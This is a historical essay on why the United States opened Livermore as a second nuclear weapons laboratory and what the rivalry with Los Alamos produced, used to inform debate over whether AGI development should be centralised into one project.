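# The founding of Livermore as a second nuclear weapons laboratory, and the question of one AGI project or several

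## How the United States came to open a second weapons laboratory, 1949–1952

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. Several Western companies are separately trying to build one, and people who write about AI policy disagree over whether that should continue. The alternative is centralisation, which would reduce Western AGI development to one project that alone trains the most advanced models. The United States once faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Until 1952 a single laboratory designed them. That year, after a long quarrel, the government opened a second one at Livermore, California, and it has kept both ever since. Researchers can therefore study more than seventy years of consequences from a government's decision to add a second project on a dangerous technology.

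A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, and needs a fission bomb to set it off. It can have a far larger yield, which is the energy the explosion releases, measured in tons of TNT.

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners, owned and paid for the weapons programme. Norris Bradbury had by then succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee (GAC), the AEC's panel of scientific advisers.

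### The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, much sooner than Western experts had expected. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence took this as proof that the United States needed a hydrogen bomb at once. Teller had argued for one at Los Alamos during the war and then, with little success, from the University of Chicago. Lawrence, a Nobel laureate, ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley and knew how Washington worked. That autumn he went there to lobby Congress and to get the armed forces, which had never asked for a hydrogen bomb, to state a formal requirement for one. Anne Fitzpatrick recounts this in *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of the dissertation on the early hydrogen bomb programme that she wrote while working at Los Alamos.

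The GAC met over three days at the end of October and advised against a high-priority hydrogen bomb programme. Its reasons were technical and moral, according to *Ernest Lawrence in the Cold War*, a history by the American Institute of Physics. Oppenheimer wanted the country to rely on the atomic bombs it already knew how to make. President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950 and told the AEC to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

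Teller had apparently proposed a second laboratory as early as October 1949. Soon after the GAC reported, he discussed the idea with Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to Tom Ramos's *How did Livermore get involved anyway?*, which openly casts Lawrence as its hero, McMahon wondered whether moving hydrogen bomb development to a new laboratory might spur Los Alamos to work harder.

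In March 1950 Bradbury responded to Truman's order by lengthening the working week at Los Alamos from forty hours to forty-eight and planning to hire several hundred people. Teller complained to congressional staff that most of the recruits were new PhDs and only about a tenth were theoretical physicists. He toured the universities himself and was shocked at how coldly his younger colleagues received him. Some disliked the secrecy and the loyalty checks, and some had moral objections to the bomb.

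In February and March 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the idea that made a hydrogen bomb workable. The GAC came round to the new approach in June, but the quarrel continued because by then it was also about who should be in charge. Teller wanted a separate thermonuclear division under his own direction. Bradbury told the AEC that most of the Los Alamos scientists would rather see Teller stay in Chicago than have the laboratory reorganized to suit him. This exchange appears in the *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Gregg Herken's history of the physicists involved. Bradbury gave the engineering of the first full test to Marshall Holloway, and Teller left in the autumn.

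Teller had reasons besides wounded pride. In *Starting Livermore*, a recollection recorded in 1996, he argued that science normally corrects its mistakes through wide discussion, but secrecy had confined discussion of the hydrogen bomb to a handful of people, whose disagreements had nearly stopped the work. Since the subject would stay secret, he saw two competing groups as the remaining safeguard, because a wrong decision by one would be less likely to settle the matter. He added that he could not argue for this while on the Los Alamos payroll. This is a better argument than the one about speed, and it does not depend on anyone at Los Alamos being lazy or incompetent. But he gave it in this form more than forty years later, and his complaints at the time were mostly about delay and Los Alamos's management.

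### The GAC's objections

Shortly before the spring tests of 1951, Teller had sent Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, a thirteen-page plan for a new site in Boulder, Colorado. It called for fifty scientists to start with, four to five million dollars of equipment in the first year, and fairly routine operation by the spring or summer of 1952. Dean was sceptical, as was Enrico Fermi, one of Teller's closest friends, who said Teller had little grasp of the scientific and engineering problems involved in turning a brilliant idea into a finished weapon.

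In December 1951, Teller told the GAC in person that Los Alamos had become too rigid to explore thermonuclear weapons properly. He admitted that his recruiting had been disappointing, which he blamed partly on rebuffs from Los Alamos, but he thought competent people would come to a new and more flexible laboratory. According to the meeting's minutes, cited by Fitzpatrick, Oppenheimer spoke for the whole committee in conceding that some lines of thermonuclear work needed more serious thought. He also conceded that Los Alamos worked from one test to the next, and that its basic structure had hardly changed since 1943 and no longer suited its job. The committee still turned Teller down, apparently because its members thought these faults should be fixed at Los Alamos rather than by building a second laboratory.

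The other consideration was staff. At the end of 1949 the theoretical division at Los Alamos had twenty-two full-time theoreticians, and in the summer of 1950 Teller and the physicist John Wheeler counted only about a dozen of the division's members at work on the hydrogen bomb. When Wheeler moved to Princeton in 1951 to set up a small thermonuclear group, Dean saw it as desertion and Bradbury feared that it would weaken Los Alamos further. The full rival laboratory that Teller proposed threatened to draw away even more people. Dean appears to have taken this risk seriously. His concerns led to an understanding, once Livermore opened, that the new laboratory would not compete with Los Alamos for staff or scarce materials, or duplicate its designs, as Ramos reports in another essay, *The Second Weapons Lab*.

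### The Air Force, a commissioner and Congress

Teller found more support outside the AEC. The Air Force wanted very powerful bombs for its long-range bombers, while the Army and Navy wanted small ones for battlefields and carrier aircraft, and all three services brought their demands to one laboratory. Oppenheimer made matters worse by taking part in Vista, a study which held that small atomic weapons were the key to defending Europe. According to Ramos, Air Force officers took the study as an attack on their strategy.

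David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, became Teller's main ally. In January 1952 he asked Teller to brief Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force. Finletter supposedly rose to his feet and said "give us this weapon and we'll rule the world", though Fitzpatrick's *Conclusion* reports the line only as an allegation. More importantly, the Air Force then threatened to set up its own laboratory in Chicago unless the AEC acted first. The threat was partly a bluff, whether or not Griggs saw it that way. Herken notes that in March Griggs still had Pentagon lawyers looking into whether the Air Force could legally run a nuclear weapons laboratory.

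That same month Teller briefed Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, and Griggs drafted a memorandum for Lovett. Teller then went before a group from the National Security Council that included Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the AEC chairman, Gordon Dean. The chairman was furious. "Teller has end-runned it again," he wrote in his diary. He added that the men at the top did not know what the matter was about, while he lived with it every day.

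Congress also kept up the pressure. Staff of the Joint Committee had been interviewing Teller since 1949, and he used the interviews to persuade them that Bradbury had held the project back. They also heard privately from Griggs, whom they agreed to call "Mr. X" because he had no permission to talk to them. A visiting military analyst, Bernard Brodie, told them in early 1952 that Los Alamos was a "national disaster" and that the government should replace its entire leadership.

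The AEC itself was divided. Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, wanted a second laboratory, and in December 1951 he approached Lawrence about starting one near Berkeley. Murray accused Dean, the chairman, of trying to scare him off with a story that Bradbury would resign if the plan went through. When Murray asked Bradbury, he denied making any such threat.

### Lawrence's accelerator and the Greenhouse team

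In the usual story, Teller and the Air Force lobbied for a second laboratory for a little over a year, against Oppenheimer and a reluctant AEC. Barton Hacker, who was Livermore's own historian, calls this account "not so much wrong as partisan, highly colored, and incomplete" in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (1993). He argues that by the time the lobbyists won, Lawrence had already acquired most of a laboratory by accident.

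Early in 1950 Lawrence proposed an enormous particle accelerator that would produce neutrons to make materials for bombs. These included plutonium and tritium, a scarce radioactive form of hydrogen that scientists then thought a hydrogen bomb would need. The AEC approved a prototype little more than a week after Truman's decision. Its vacuum chamber was sixty feet long and sixty feet in diameter, far too big for Berkeley, so Lawrence took over a disused naval air station at Livermore, forty miles to the southeast. A subsidiary of Standard Oil began building there in June 1950.

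The accelerator never ran without trouble. The prototype had cost $21 million by mid-1952, AIP reports, and the need for it was disappearing because prospectors had found large uranium deposits on the Colorado Plateau and new reactors in South Carolina would soon make the same materials for much less. The AEC ended the programme in August 1952. It still owned the large site, which had a connection to Lawrence.

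The staff came from a second project. In February 1950 Herbert York, who had just finished his doctorate under Lawrence, heard that Los Alamos was short of staff. He and a colleague, Hugh Bradner, flew there and committed to carrying out a million-dollar measurement at Operation Greenhouse, a test series planned for the Pacific in spring 1951. One Greenhouse test, George, was meant to show that a fission explosion could ignite thermonuclear fuel, and the Berkeley team would measure the temperature of the burning fuel. The team also outgrew Berkeley, and rehearsed at Livermore with a 200-foot length of vacuum pipe. Fifty-four people from the Radiation Laboratory took part. The explosion on 9 May 1951 destroyed their detectors in a fraction of a second, but the readings had already travelled through buried cables to a recording station. The experiment was a complete success. Afterwards the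 group broke up and York went back to teaching.

So when Murray came to see Lawrence that December, Lawrence could offer something quite different from Teller's plan. He had a site, some buildings and young physicists with experience of a nuclear test. York later observed that this changed the argument. The AEC could now add a branch to a laboratory it already funded, rather than create an expensive new institution with no agreed site or management. Oppenheimer and Dean both told the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that this had helped change their minds, and Dean spoke of "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows" ready to staff the place.

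That testimony may not be fully reliable, because both men were speaking two years after the event and Oppenheimer was defending himself against people who held his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. He had every reason to describe his retreat as a response to a better proposal rather than a defeat. Fitzpatrick thinks the Air Force's threat left Dean with little choice, and Hacker himself writes that the AEC could no longer resist the pressure. The two accounts are reasonably compatible. The AEC agreed to a second laboratory in the spring of 1952 because of political pressure, and Lawrence's leftover resources explain why it chose this laboratory and why the laboratory was so cheap.

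On 27 May 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission decided to ask the University of California for instrumentation and component testing to support the thermonuclear programme, a much smaller request than a rival weapons laboratory. Teller suspected the plan was a charade to placate the Pentagon. He threatened to quit unless the new laboratory could design thermonuclear weapons itself, and by Ramos's account Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, gave way. Even so, Dean said that September that it would be impossible to write a specific charter for the laboratory.

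Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 people, about fifty of them still working in Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000. Los Alamos then had a projected annual budget of $41 million. York ran the laboratory but did not receive the title of director until 1954. He expected its work to be mainly supporting Los Alamos with measurements at Los Alamos tests. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), the laboratory's own account, describes the initial role similarly.

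### Was one laboratory too slow?

Teller based his public case on lost time. In 1953 the Joint Committee asked several leading scientists how much time the country had lost on the hydrogen bomb, and he put it at four years and five months, from September 1945 to February 1950. John von Neumann, Eugene Wigner and Wheeler also thought the delay serious, while Bradbury, Fermi and Isidor Rabi were less critical. Teller did not mention that he had gone back to Chicago in 1946, or that in 1947 he had suggested putting off work on the weapon for two years until computers improved.

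Fitzpatrick rejects the idea of a delay. She argues that Los Alamos was part of a larger system of reactors, factories, computers and housing, which the Army had built hurriedly for the Second World War, and that this system could not have supported a big thermonuclear programme before about 1950.

Staff was one bottleneck. The theoretical division fell from thirty-five senior people in 1945 to eight in 1946, and had recovered only to fourteen by 1948. Bradbury could not hire many more because the town had no housing for them. Computing was another bottleneck, and the division completed one problem on its punched-card machines in 1946 and two in 1947, all for fission weapons. Before the early 1950s no machine could simulate a full thermonuclear explosion, and von Neumann estimated that doing the calculations by hand would take a hundred or more people several years. According to Fitzpatrick's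 chapter *Making Light of the Light Elements*, the wartime builders had also made no provision for producing tritium in quantity. Nobody saw how serious this was, because Teller and his colleagues had badly underestimated how much tritium they needed.

A hydrogen bomb concept called the Super took up nearly all of Los Alamos's thermonuclear effort from 1942 until early 1951. Hand calculations by Ulam and a colleague in 1950 showed that it would not work, and a computer run persuaded almost everyone except Teller and Wheeler. The writers Richard Rhodes and Chuck Hansen therefore blame Teller's attachment to the Super for keeping better ideas out, as did several of his colleagues. Fitzpatrick replies that nobody can prove Teller was the biggest obstacle, and that anyone who asks what held the work up is assuming that there was a delay.

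She is persuasive on the narrower point. Most of these shortages lay outside Los Alamos, and a second laboratory in 1946 would have drawn on the same few theorists and the same computers and reactors, and might have made things worse. Teller had a point only about recruitment, since a new laboratory could perhaps attract people who would never have moved to New Mexico. The Berkeley physicists at Livermore partly fit that description.

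But her account does not refute his 1996 argument. For nine years a single laboratory put nearly all its thermonuclear effort into one bad idea, the sort of error that a competing group might catch. The Soviet programme is hard to square with any explanation based on shortages. Its scientists had no fast computers, gave little thought to their own version of the Super, and in 1953 tested a different design, though experts still disagree about whether it counts as a true hydrogen bomb. Fitzpatrick therefore grants that computers were not essential to every kind of thermonuclear weapon. The weakness in Teller's case is that he was the Super's chief advocate, so if the government had given him his own laboratory in 1946, it would very probably have worked on the Super too.

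### The Mike test and the credit for it

The first full test of the Teller–Ulam idea, named Mike, took place in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, sixty days after Livermore opened. Los Alamos people designed the device, among them Carson Mark, Conrad Longmire, Marshall Rosenbluth and Richard Garwin, along with Teller before he left. Bradbury and Holloway got it built. Garwin later said that the test would surely have come later if Teller had stayed involved, because he could not stop proposing new ideas. Both the list and the remark come from *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026). Mark Chadwick is a senior Los Alamos manager, but the dates alone rule out any real part for Livermore.

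Livermore nevertheless got most of the credit for the hydrogen bomb, which infuriated Los Alamos, as Washington Monthly recounts. The most likely explanation is that outsiders associated the bomb with Livermore because Teller, the scientist most closely identified with it, worked there by then. Livermore's backers had also demanded the laboratory for the sake of that weapon, and the bomb followed two months after the laboratory opened. Because the work was secret, newspaper readers had little else to go on.

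Washington Monthly attributes to unnamed historians the view that competition between the two laboratories gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner. The second laboratory did not exist until Mike was nearly ready, so this could be true only if the threat of a rival hurried Los Alamos along. That is possible, because Bradbury had known of Teller's ambitions since 1949 or soon after, and McMahon had hoped for this effect.

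Judging by the order of events, though, the threat of a second laboratory explains little of Los Alamos's speed. The longer working week and the hiring followed directly from Truman's decision. The GAC backed the Teller–Ulam idea in June 1951, and by that September the AEC was already briefing Congress on the device's likely yield. Murray did not approach Lawrence until December, and the Air Force took up the cause only in January. The device weighed more than eighty tons and Bradbury gave it even odds of failing, yet it exploded less than twenty months after Teller and Ulam's report of March 1951. It is hard to see how fear of a rival could have saved much more time. The campaign also took up Teller's time. Fitzpatrick estimates that through much of 1951 he probably spent more of it recruiting and talking to congressional staff than working on the bomb. A working rival might have had more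 effect, but Livermore was not yet one, and its first designs failed when they were tested in 1953 and 1954.

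## What the rivalry produced in its first fifteen years

### Three failures and a growing laboratory

Livermore fired its first nuclear device, Ruth, in Nevada on 31 March 1953, less than seven months after the laboratory opened. The test was a fizzle, meaning that its yield fell far below what its designers expected. Ruth released about 0.2 kilotons, according to *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025), a list of the laboratory's tests by the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs. More than half of the device's 300-foot steel tower was still standing afterwards. Wally Decker, a young engineer who watched through dark glasses, remembered only a small speck of light on the horizon. A second device, Ray, gave about the same yield on 11 April. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's fiftieth-anniversary history repeats a legend that the staff put Ray on a 100-foot tower to make sure nothing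 would be left of the tower.

Livermore's founders had argued that the weapons programme needed new people and new ideas. "Where are the new ideas?" Bradbury asked, according to *Koon* (Physics and History, 2020).

Livermore tested its first thermonuclear device, Koon, at Bikini Atoll on 7 April 1954. The designers expected a yield of one megaton (a million tons of TNT) and got about a tenth of that. Los Alamos exploded five devices in the same series. In *Thomas Ramos* (2021), an interview by David Zierler, the Livermore physicist and historian Tom Ramos says that all five did better than expected, and that Koon's low yield encouraged people who already thought the second laboratory was a joke. The AEC's new chairman, Lewis Strauss, had forbidden officials to tell reporters anything about the tests, so the reporters had to guess, and they credited Livermore with the Los Alamos explosions.

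Livermore kept growing throughout, from 300 people at the end of 1952 to 1,000 by the end of its first year and 3,100 within five years. It reached 1,000 after two failures and before its first success, a test named Tesla that yielded about seven kilotons on 1 March 1955. The opening budget of $600,000 would have been $600 per person for a staff of 1,000, so the AEC must have increased its spending many times over. Some of the new staff did not work on the failed designs, because Herbert York's plan for the laboratory also included measurements at both laboratories' tests, research on fusion energy and basic physics.

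Livermore's first three devices failed in just over a year. A company with that record would probably have run out of investors, but Livermore had a single sponsor, the AEC, and the people who had forced the AEC to open the laboratory were still watching. The AEC also had a more respectable reason for patience. The Los Alamos devices worked, so the country did not depend on Livermore's, and the AEC could afford to fund risky designs. But the same patience would have protected a laboratory that never produced anything useful, and in April 1954 it would have been hard to tell whether Livermore was one.

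### How the competition worked

The two laboratories had essentially the same mission but went about it differently. In *Warhead politics*, a political science thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sybil Francis (1995) attributes their strategies to military demand for nuclear weapons, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, support in Congress for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". Livermore also issued the thesis as one of its own reports, so it is not wholly an outsider's account.

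The early record fits this explanation quite well. Los Alamos was busy with the large hydrogen bombs that the Air Force wanted, which left other military needs for Livermore to meet. The Army was interested in atomic shells between 8 and 11 inches across, and the Air Force also foresaw a need for nuclear anti-aircraft missiles. Livermore concentrated on small fission weapons, and its first assignments included a warhead for the Little John and Terrier missiles and a shell for the 155-millimetre howitzer. It also chose to work on smaller hydrogen bombs than those Los Alamos was building.

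The rule against duplication grew out of an understanding reached when Livermore opened, prompted by Gordon Dean's worries about staff. The laboratories seem to have avoided duplication in nuclear propulsion too. Both began work in 1955 on Rover, a nuclear rocket for space travel. In 1957 Livermore turned to Pluto, a nuclear engine for a low-flying cruise missile, and Los Alamos continued with the rocket.

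Support in Congress presumably mattered most while Livermore had little to show. Livermore's position as the newcomer had a more lasting effect. A laboratory that may not copy the established one and has to justify its existence has good reason to promise things that the established one considers too difficult. Francis made a similar point to Markoff (2011) in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, saying that the competition had led Livermore to "a less conservative approach to weapons design and riskier endeavors". In her research she had found a photograph from the 1955 tests that showed a weapons developer sitting on a several-kiloton suitcase bomb with his lunch. She contrasted this casualness with the more formal and bureaucratic culture at Los Alamos.

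The two laboratories competed for the next assignment, rather as two research groups apply to one funder. The AEC owned both, the University of California ran both under contract, and the armed services asked for weapons that the AEC paid to develop. Neither laboratory could keep a profit, and the rule against duplication discouraged them from offering the same thing. They did not much resemble two firms selling the same product, which compete largely on price and quality and can go out of business. Competing for assignments rewards ambitious promises and gives nobody much reason to tell the customer that the existing weapon is good enough. The events of 1953 and 1954 suggest that the penalty for breaking such a promise was small.

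The rivalry was nonetheless real. Ramos describes finding a top-secret Los Alamos document from the 1960s with a handwritten instruction never to show it to a Livermore physicist.

### Teller's promise to the Navy

The best evidence for the two-laboratory system in these years is the W47, the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile. In 1956 the Navy planned to deploy submarines in 1965 that would each carry four 80-ton Jupiter S ballistic missiles lying on their sides. The missiles were that large because they had to carry the hydrogen bombs of the time.

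That summer the Navy sponsored a study of anti-submarine warfare, Project Nobska, at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. On 18 July Edward Teller told a symposium there that a much lighter one-megaton warhead would be feasible within five years, and that warheads would soon fit inside a torpedo. Someone asked whether this could help the missile programme. "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" he replied, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. He had publicly committed his colleagues to far more than anyone had shown to be possible. Teller recalled that their hair stood on end when he told them.

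Accounts differ on what Los Alamos thought. Teller remembered everyone at the meeting, including the people from Los Alamos, saying it could not be done in the near future. Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 1*, a naval history blog post, reports that Carson Mark of Los Alamos answered that half a megaton was achievable in the time. The Navy then concluded that either figure would do. Both accounts could be true if Mark rejected one megaton and offered half.

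If Mark was right about half a megaton, the Navy could have had its small missile with a Los Alamos warhead, and Livermore added only yield that the Navy could have done without. But Mark gave his estimate in reply to Teller, and until then the Navy had been planning around a far heavier missile, which suggests that nobody at Los Alamos had volunteered a lighter warhead before. The most likely benefit of the rivalry in this case is that it prompted Teller's offer and then Mark's counter-offer.

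The warhead was also only one of several things that made Polaris possible. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, the leader of the team that studied the missile's payload recalls cutting it from the Jupiter's 3,500 pounds to less than 850. The team was also counting on a lighter guidance system from Charles Stark Draper at MIT and on new solid propellants. Together these changes cut the missile's size and weight by more than a factor of four, and a submarine could carry sixteen of the missiles upright.

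The Navy created the Polaris programme in December 1956 and still aimed for 1965. By the end of 1957 Livermore had successfully tested designs in Nevada, and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik. The Secretary of Defense then brought the date forward to 1960. Livermore's designers made their main advances in the summer of 1958 and confirmed them in Pacific tests, a few months before the United States suspended nuclear testing.

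The Navy deployed the first Polaris missiles with the W47 in 1960, within the five years Teller had promised. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), an article published by Los Alamos, says that Teller's audacity "proved justified" and calls the warhead a turning point in weapon design. Praise from the rival laboratory is fairly strong evidence that the achievement was real. In May 1962 the submarine Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded as intended.

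### What went wrong with the W47

Many of the other warheads would not have worked. The fullest public account is Livermore's own *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987).

Weapon designers try to ensure that a warhead cannot produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its ordinary explosive at one point. Livermore had not achieved this for the W47 by the time testing stopped in 1958, and without tests it could not develop an inherently safe version. The designers instead added a mechanical safety device, as others had done successfully. Corrosion later jammed the mechanism. In many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, it would not arm fully, which meant that "a large fraction of the W47 warheads would be duds". The number of duds was rising as the warheads aged. Miller and colleagues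 give no percentage.

Livermore solved the problem by replacing the W47 warhead's fission trigger with a safer one, which it checked in a nuclear test. It also had to deal with corrosion in the nuclear material, and the worst-affected warheads were withdrawn from service. Another test showed that part of the W47 was vulnerable to anti-missile defences, so Livermore modified the design.

Haste and the halt in testing explain the need for the safety device at least as well as Livermore's appetite for risk does. Testing resumed in late 1961, so if the Navy had kept to its 1965 date, the designers would have had about three years to develop a trigger that needed no such device.

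Livermore's designs do not look unusually faulty next to those of Los Alamos either. Of the sixteen Livermore designs that entered service after 1958, six (38 per cent) later developed problems that took nuclear tests to identify or resolve, compared with nine of twenty-five (36 per cent) for Los Alamos. With numbers this small, that is no real difference. Miller and colleagues were arguing for continued testing, so they had a motive to list many problems but no obvious motive to flatter Los Alamos. Their count does not reflect severity, however, and a dud warhead on the country's missile submarines was about as severe as a fault could be.

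Los Alamos had a comparable failure, however. In 1959 two accidents there with a conventional explosive killed six people, and the laboratory switched to a safer explosive in the W52, a warhead for an Army missile. The scientists were confident enough not to test the new version before it entered service in April 1962. When they tested it later, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for military use. They had a working replacement within three months.

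Having two laboratories gave the country some protection against such faults, since Los Alamos warheads sat on the Atlas and Minuteman missiles while Livermore's were deployed at sea. The protection was incomplete because both laboratories had underestimated the effects of radioactive ageing, which caused problems in six Los Alamos designs, including those Atlas and Minuteman warheads, and in one Livermore design. Two design teams are less likely to share a mistake than one team is to make it, but these two relied on much the same physics and the same limited record of tests.

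### Whether the rivalry fed the arms race

Francis told Markoff that competition between the laboratories was "as significant — or even more significant" than competition with the Soviet Union in driving innovation in the arms race. She meant this partly as a recommendation, as she was exploring whether governments should set their own laboratories against each other more often. Someone who wanted fewer nuclear weapons could read it as an indictment. Admirers and critics of the two-laboratory system largely agree that it produced weapons the country would otherwise have had later or not at all, but disagree about whether that was good.

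The case for the rivalry is that Livermore pursued small weapons while Los Alamos was occupied with large ones, and small warheads made a missile force practical sooner. The submarine-launched Polaris arguably also made the world safer, because submarines are hard to find and a country that can retaliate after an attack has less reason to fire first. Francis gives the rivalry credit for intercontinental missiles too. But Los Alamos designed the warhead for the Atlas D and one for the first Minuteman, so the rivalry can have helped those missiles only by spurring Los Alamos.

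Critics answer that the laboratories created the demand they then met. Polaris fits this description, since the Navy wrote its requirement for a small missile after Teller had offered the warhead. The howitzer shell may also fit, because the Army had been interested in shells of 8 inches or more and Livermore later supplied one of about 6 inches. Dominic Zupo's undergraduate thesis, *Eternal Hunger*, makes a similar charge about the present day and casts Livermore as a driver of a new arms race.

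Pluto supports the critics less clearly. Livermore designed and built reactors for the nuclear-powered cruise missile, and all six reactor tests went without failure. The government still stopped the project in the summer of 1964 because the armed services had made no firm commitment to it. Livermore had spent seven years on a weapon that no service firmly wanted, which supports the complaint that laboratories push technology, but it could not keep the project going without that commitment.

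The critics also argue that the rivalry hardened resistance to a ban on nuclear testing. The laboratories had an interest in testing. In September 1957 Livermore carried out the first contained underground nuclear explosion, which Teller and David Griggs had proposed. Underground testing allowed the programme to continue after the treaty of 1963 confined American tests to underground sites. President Kennedy promised in return to maintain modern weapons laboratories and an "aggressive" programme of underground tests.

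An episode in 1987 illustrates the same interest. Six members of Congress asked Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, to let one of his physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether existing weapons needed nuclear tests to stay reliable. Batzel agreed, but he also had George Miller, a senior manager, prepare a separate report. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder found that the existing weapons deserved a high degree of confidence and that the country could rebuild them without test explosions. Miller and colleagues concluded that further limits on testing would damage confidence in the weapons, regardless of any preparations.

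This is good evidence that Livermore's management opposed tighter limits, but poor evidence against having two laboratories, because a single weapons laboratory would have had just as much reason to defend testing. The dissent in this case came from inside Livermore, not from its rival.

### Separating the rivalry from money and the Soviet Union

Spending on weapons and fear of the Soviet Union were both high in Livermore's early years, so the new warheads that appeared after 1952 are by themselves weak evidence of the rivalry's effect. The exchange at Nobska is better evidence, because Teller and Mark gave the same customer different answers to the same question, with the same Soviet threat in view. Historians could look for more such cases by comparing the two laboratories' proposals for each requirement with what eventually worked, as far as secrecy allows. They could also compare fields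 in which the laboratories competed with fields that one had largely to itself, such as nuclear rockets after 1957. If Los Alamos moved faster where it had a rival, and funding was similar in both kinds of field, that would be evidence that the rivalry helped.

According to Miller and colleagues, ten new weapon designs entered service between the end of the testing moratorium in 1961 and 1964. In 1970 the stockpile contained only four designs newer than those. Both laboratories were open throughout, so something other than their rivalry must have caused most of the slowdown, perhaps weaker military demand or maturing technology. These counts are only a rough check and do not refute Francis, who was talking about innovation rather than numbers. But if two laboratories competing for assignments could create their own demand, the number of new designs should not have fallen so sharply.

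## How the two laboratories check each other, and the case for closing one

### After the last test

Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in September 1992, a test could expose a designer's mistake, as tests did with Livermore's first three devices. After that, a design error or an unexpected effect of ageing could go unnoticed for as long as the weapon stayed in storage. The laboratories still had old test data, computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, but a team that checks its simulations with its own methods tends to repeat its errors. The other laboratory's experts therefore became the main outside check. This role gave Livermore a new purpose at about the time the end of the Cold War weakened its old one, designing new weapons.

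The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how the laboratories check each other. Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and physical models, including models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. Both laboratories tend to trust the results when two teams with different assumptions get similar ones, and the teams try to find out why when they don't. Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics and design at Livermore, told Bartman that the laboratories deliberately keep their codes separate, although they share Livermore's Sierra supercomputer.

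This is close to Teller's 1996 argument that secrecy rules out ordinary scientific criticism, so a second group has to supply it. But the benefit lasts only as long as the two groups think differently. Staff now move between the laboratories, and officials encourage the laboratories to share codes and methods. Both trends worried some observers the committee heard from. If the two laboratories used the same code, they would cost nearly as much as before but check each other much less well.

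### The yearly assessment

In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, and he ordered a yearly report on whether its weapons were still safe and reliable. Congress later wrote the procedure into law. Each laboratory's director has to assess the weapons that laboratory is responsible for. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the steps at Los Alamos.

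Managers at Los Alamos and at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts, draft a report on each weapon that summarises recent inspections, flight tests and calculations. Livermore's experts and others comment on the April draft. Four teams at Livermore separately assess the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. They give the Los Alamos technical staff a preliminary report in April and brief the director in August. A "red team" with members from all three laboratories challenges the assessments through the spring and summer.

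The law, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, gives the teams of visiting experts access to all inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, and directs them to do their own calculations and experiments. In the 1960s, by contrast, the two laboratories kept secrets from each other.

The director makes the decision, and neither group of reviewers can block it. By 30 September the director signs a letter that states, among other things, whether the country needs a nuclear test to resolve a problem. The letter must summarise the reviewers' findings, and it goes to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their two departments. The secretaries must pass it to the President unchanged, with any comments, by 1 February, and the President must send it to Congress by 15 March.

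So a director can reject a criticism but would find it hard to hide it. The arrangement has two weaknesses. The director writes the summary of the criticism, and the law keeps the documents secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the summary is fair. The law also requires the red team, but it allows the fuller assessments by the other laboratory's teams without requiring them.

In 1996 and 1997 the laboratories tried a more demanding check than the present one. Two complete teams, one from each laboratory, separately re-examined the W76 warhead from its design to its inspection history. The laboratories then replaced this with reviews they found less cumbersome. Under the present system, the other laboratory's findings go to the director who asked for them, and no funding depends on them. Laboratory directors told the National Academies committee that the system works because neither laboratory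 wins or loses.

### What the reviews have found

Each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. The National Academies committee admitted that few have led to a major change of course. It thought this was partly because the design teams are usually right, and partly because designers who prepare for a review tend to find their own mistakes first. Both explanations are plausible. The committee also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear cases, but without tests, a problem that both laboratories had missed might still be unknown.

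The committee's examples support outside review in general more strongly than they support a second laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore settled some long-standing differences over plutonium's behaviour by comparing their approaches. But when they disagreed about how plutonium ages, the method both adopted was suggested by someone who had experience with nuclear fuel but not with weapons. At Sandia, which has no American counterpart, internal reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety feature, and a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment found it.

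A rival can also raise a false alarm. As the Cold War was ending, Livermore reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, wrongly found it unsafe, and recommended that the government not build it. Los Alamos took this as an insult, according to Washington Monthly.

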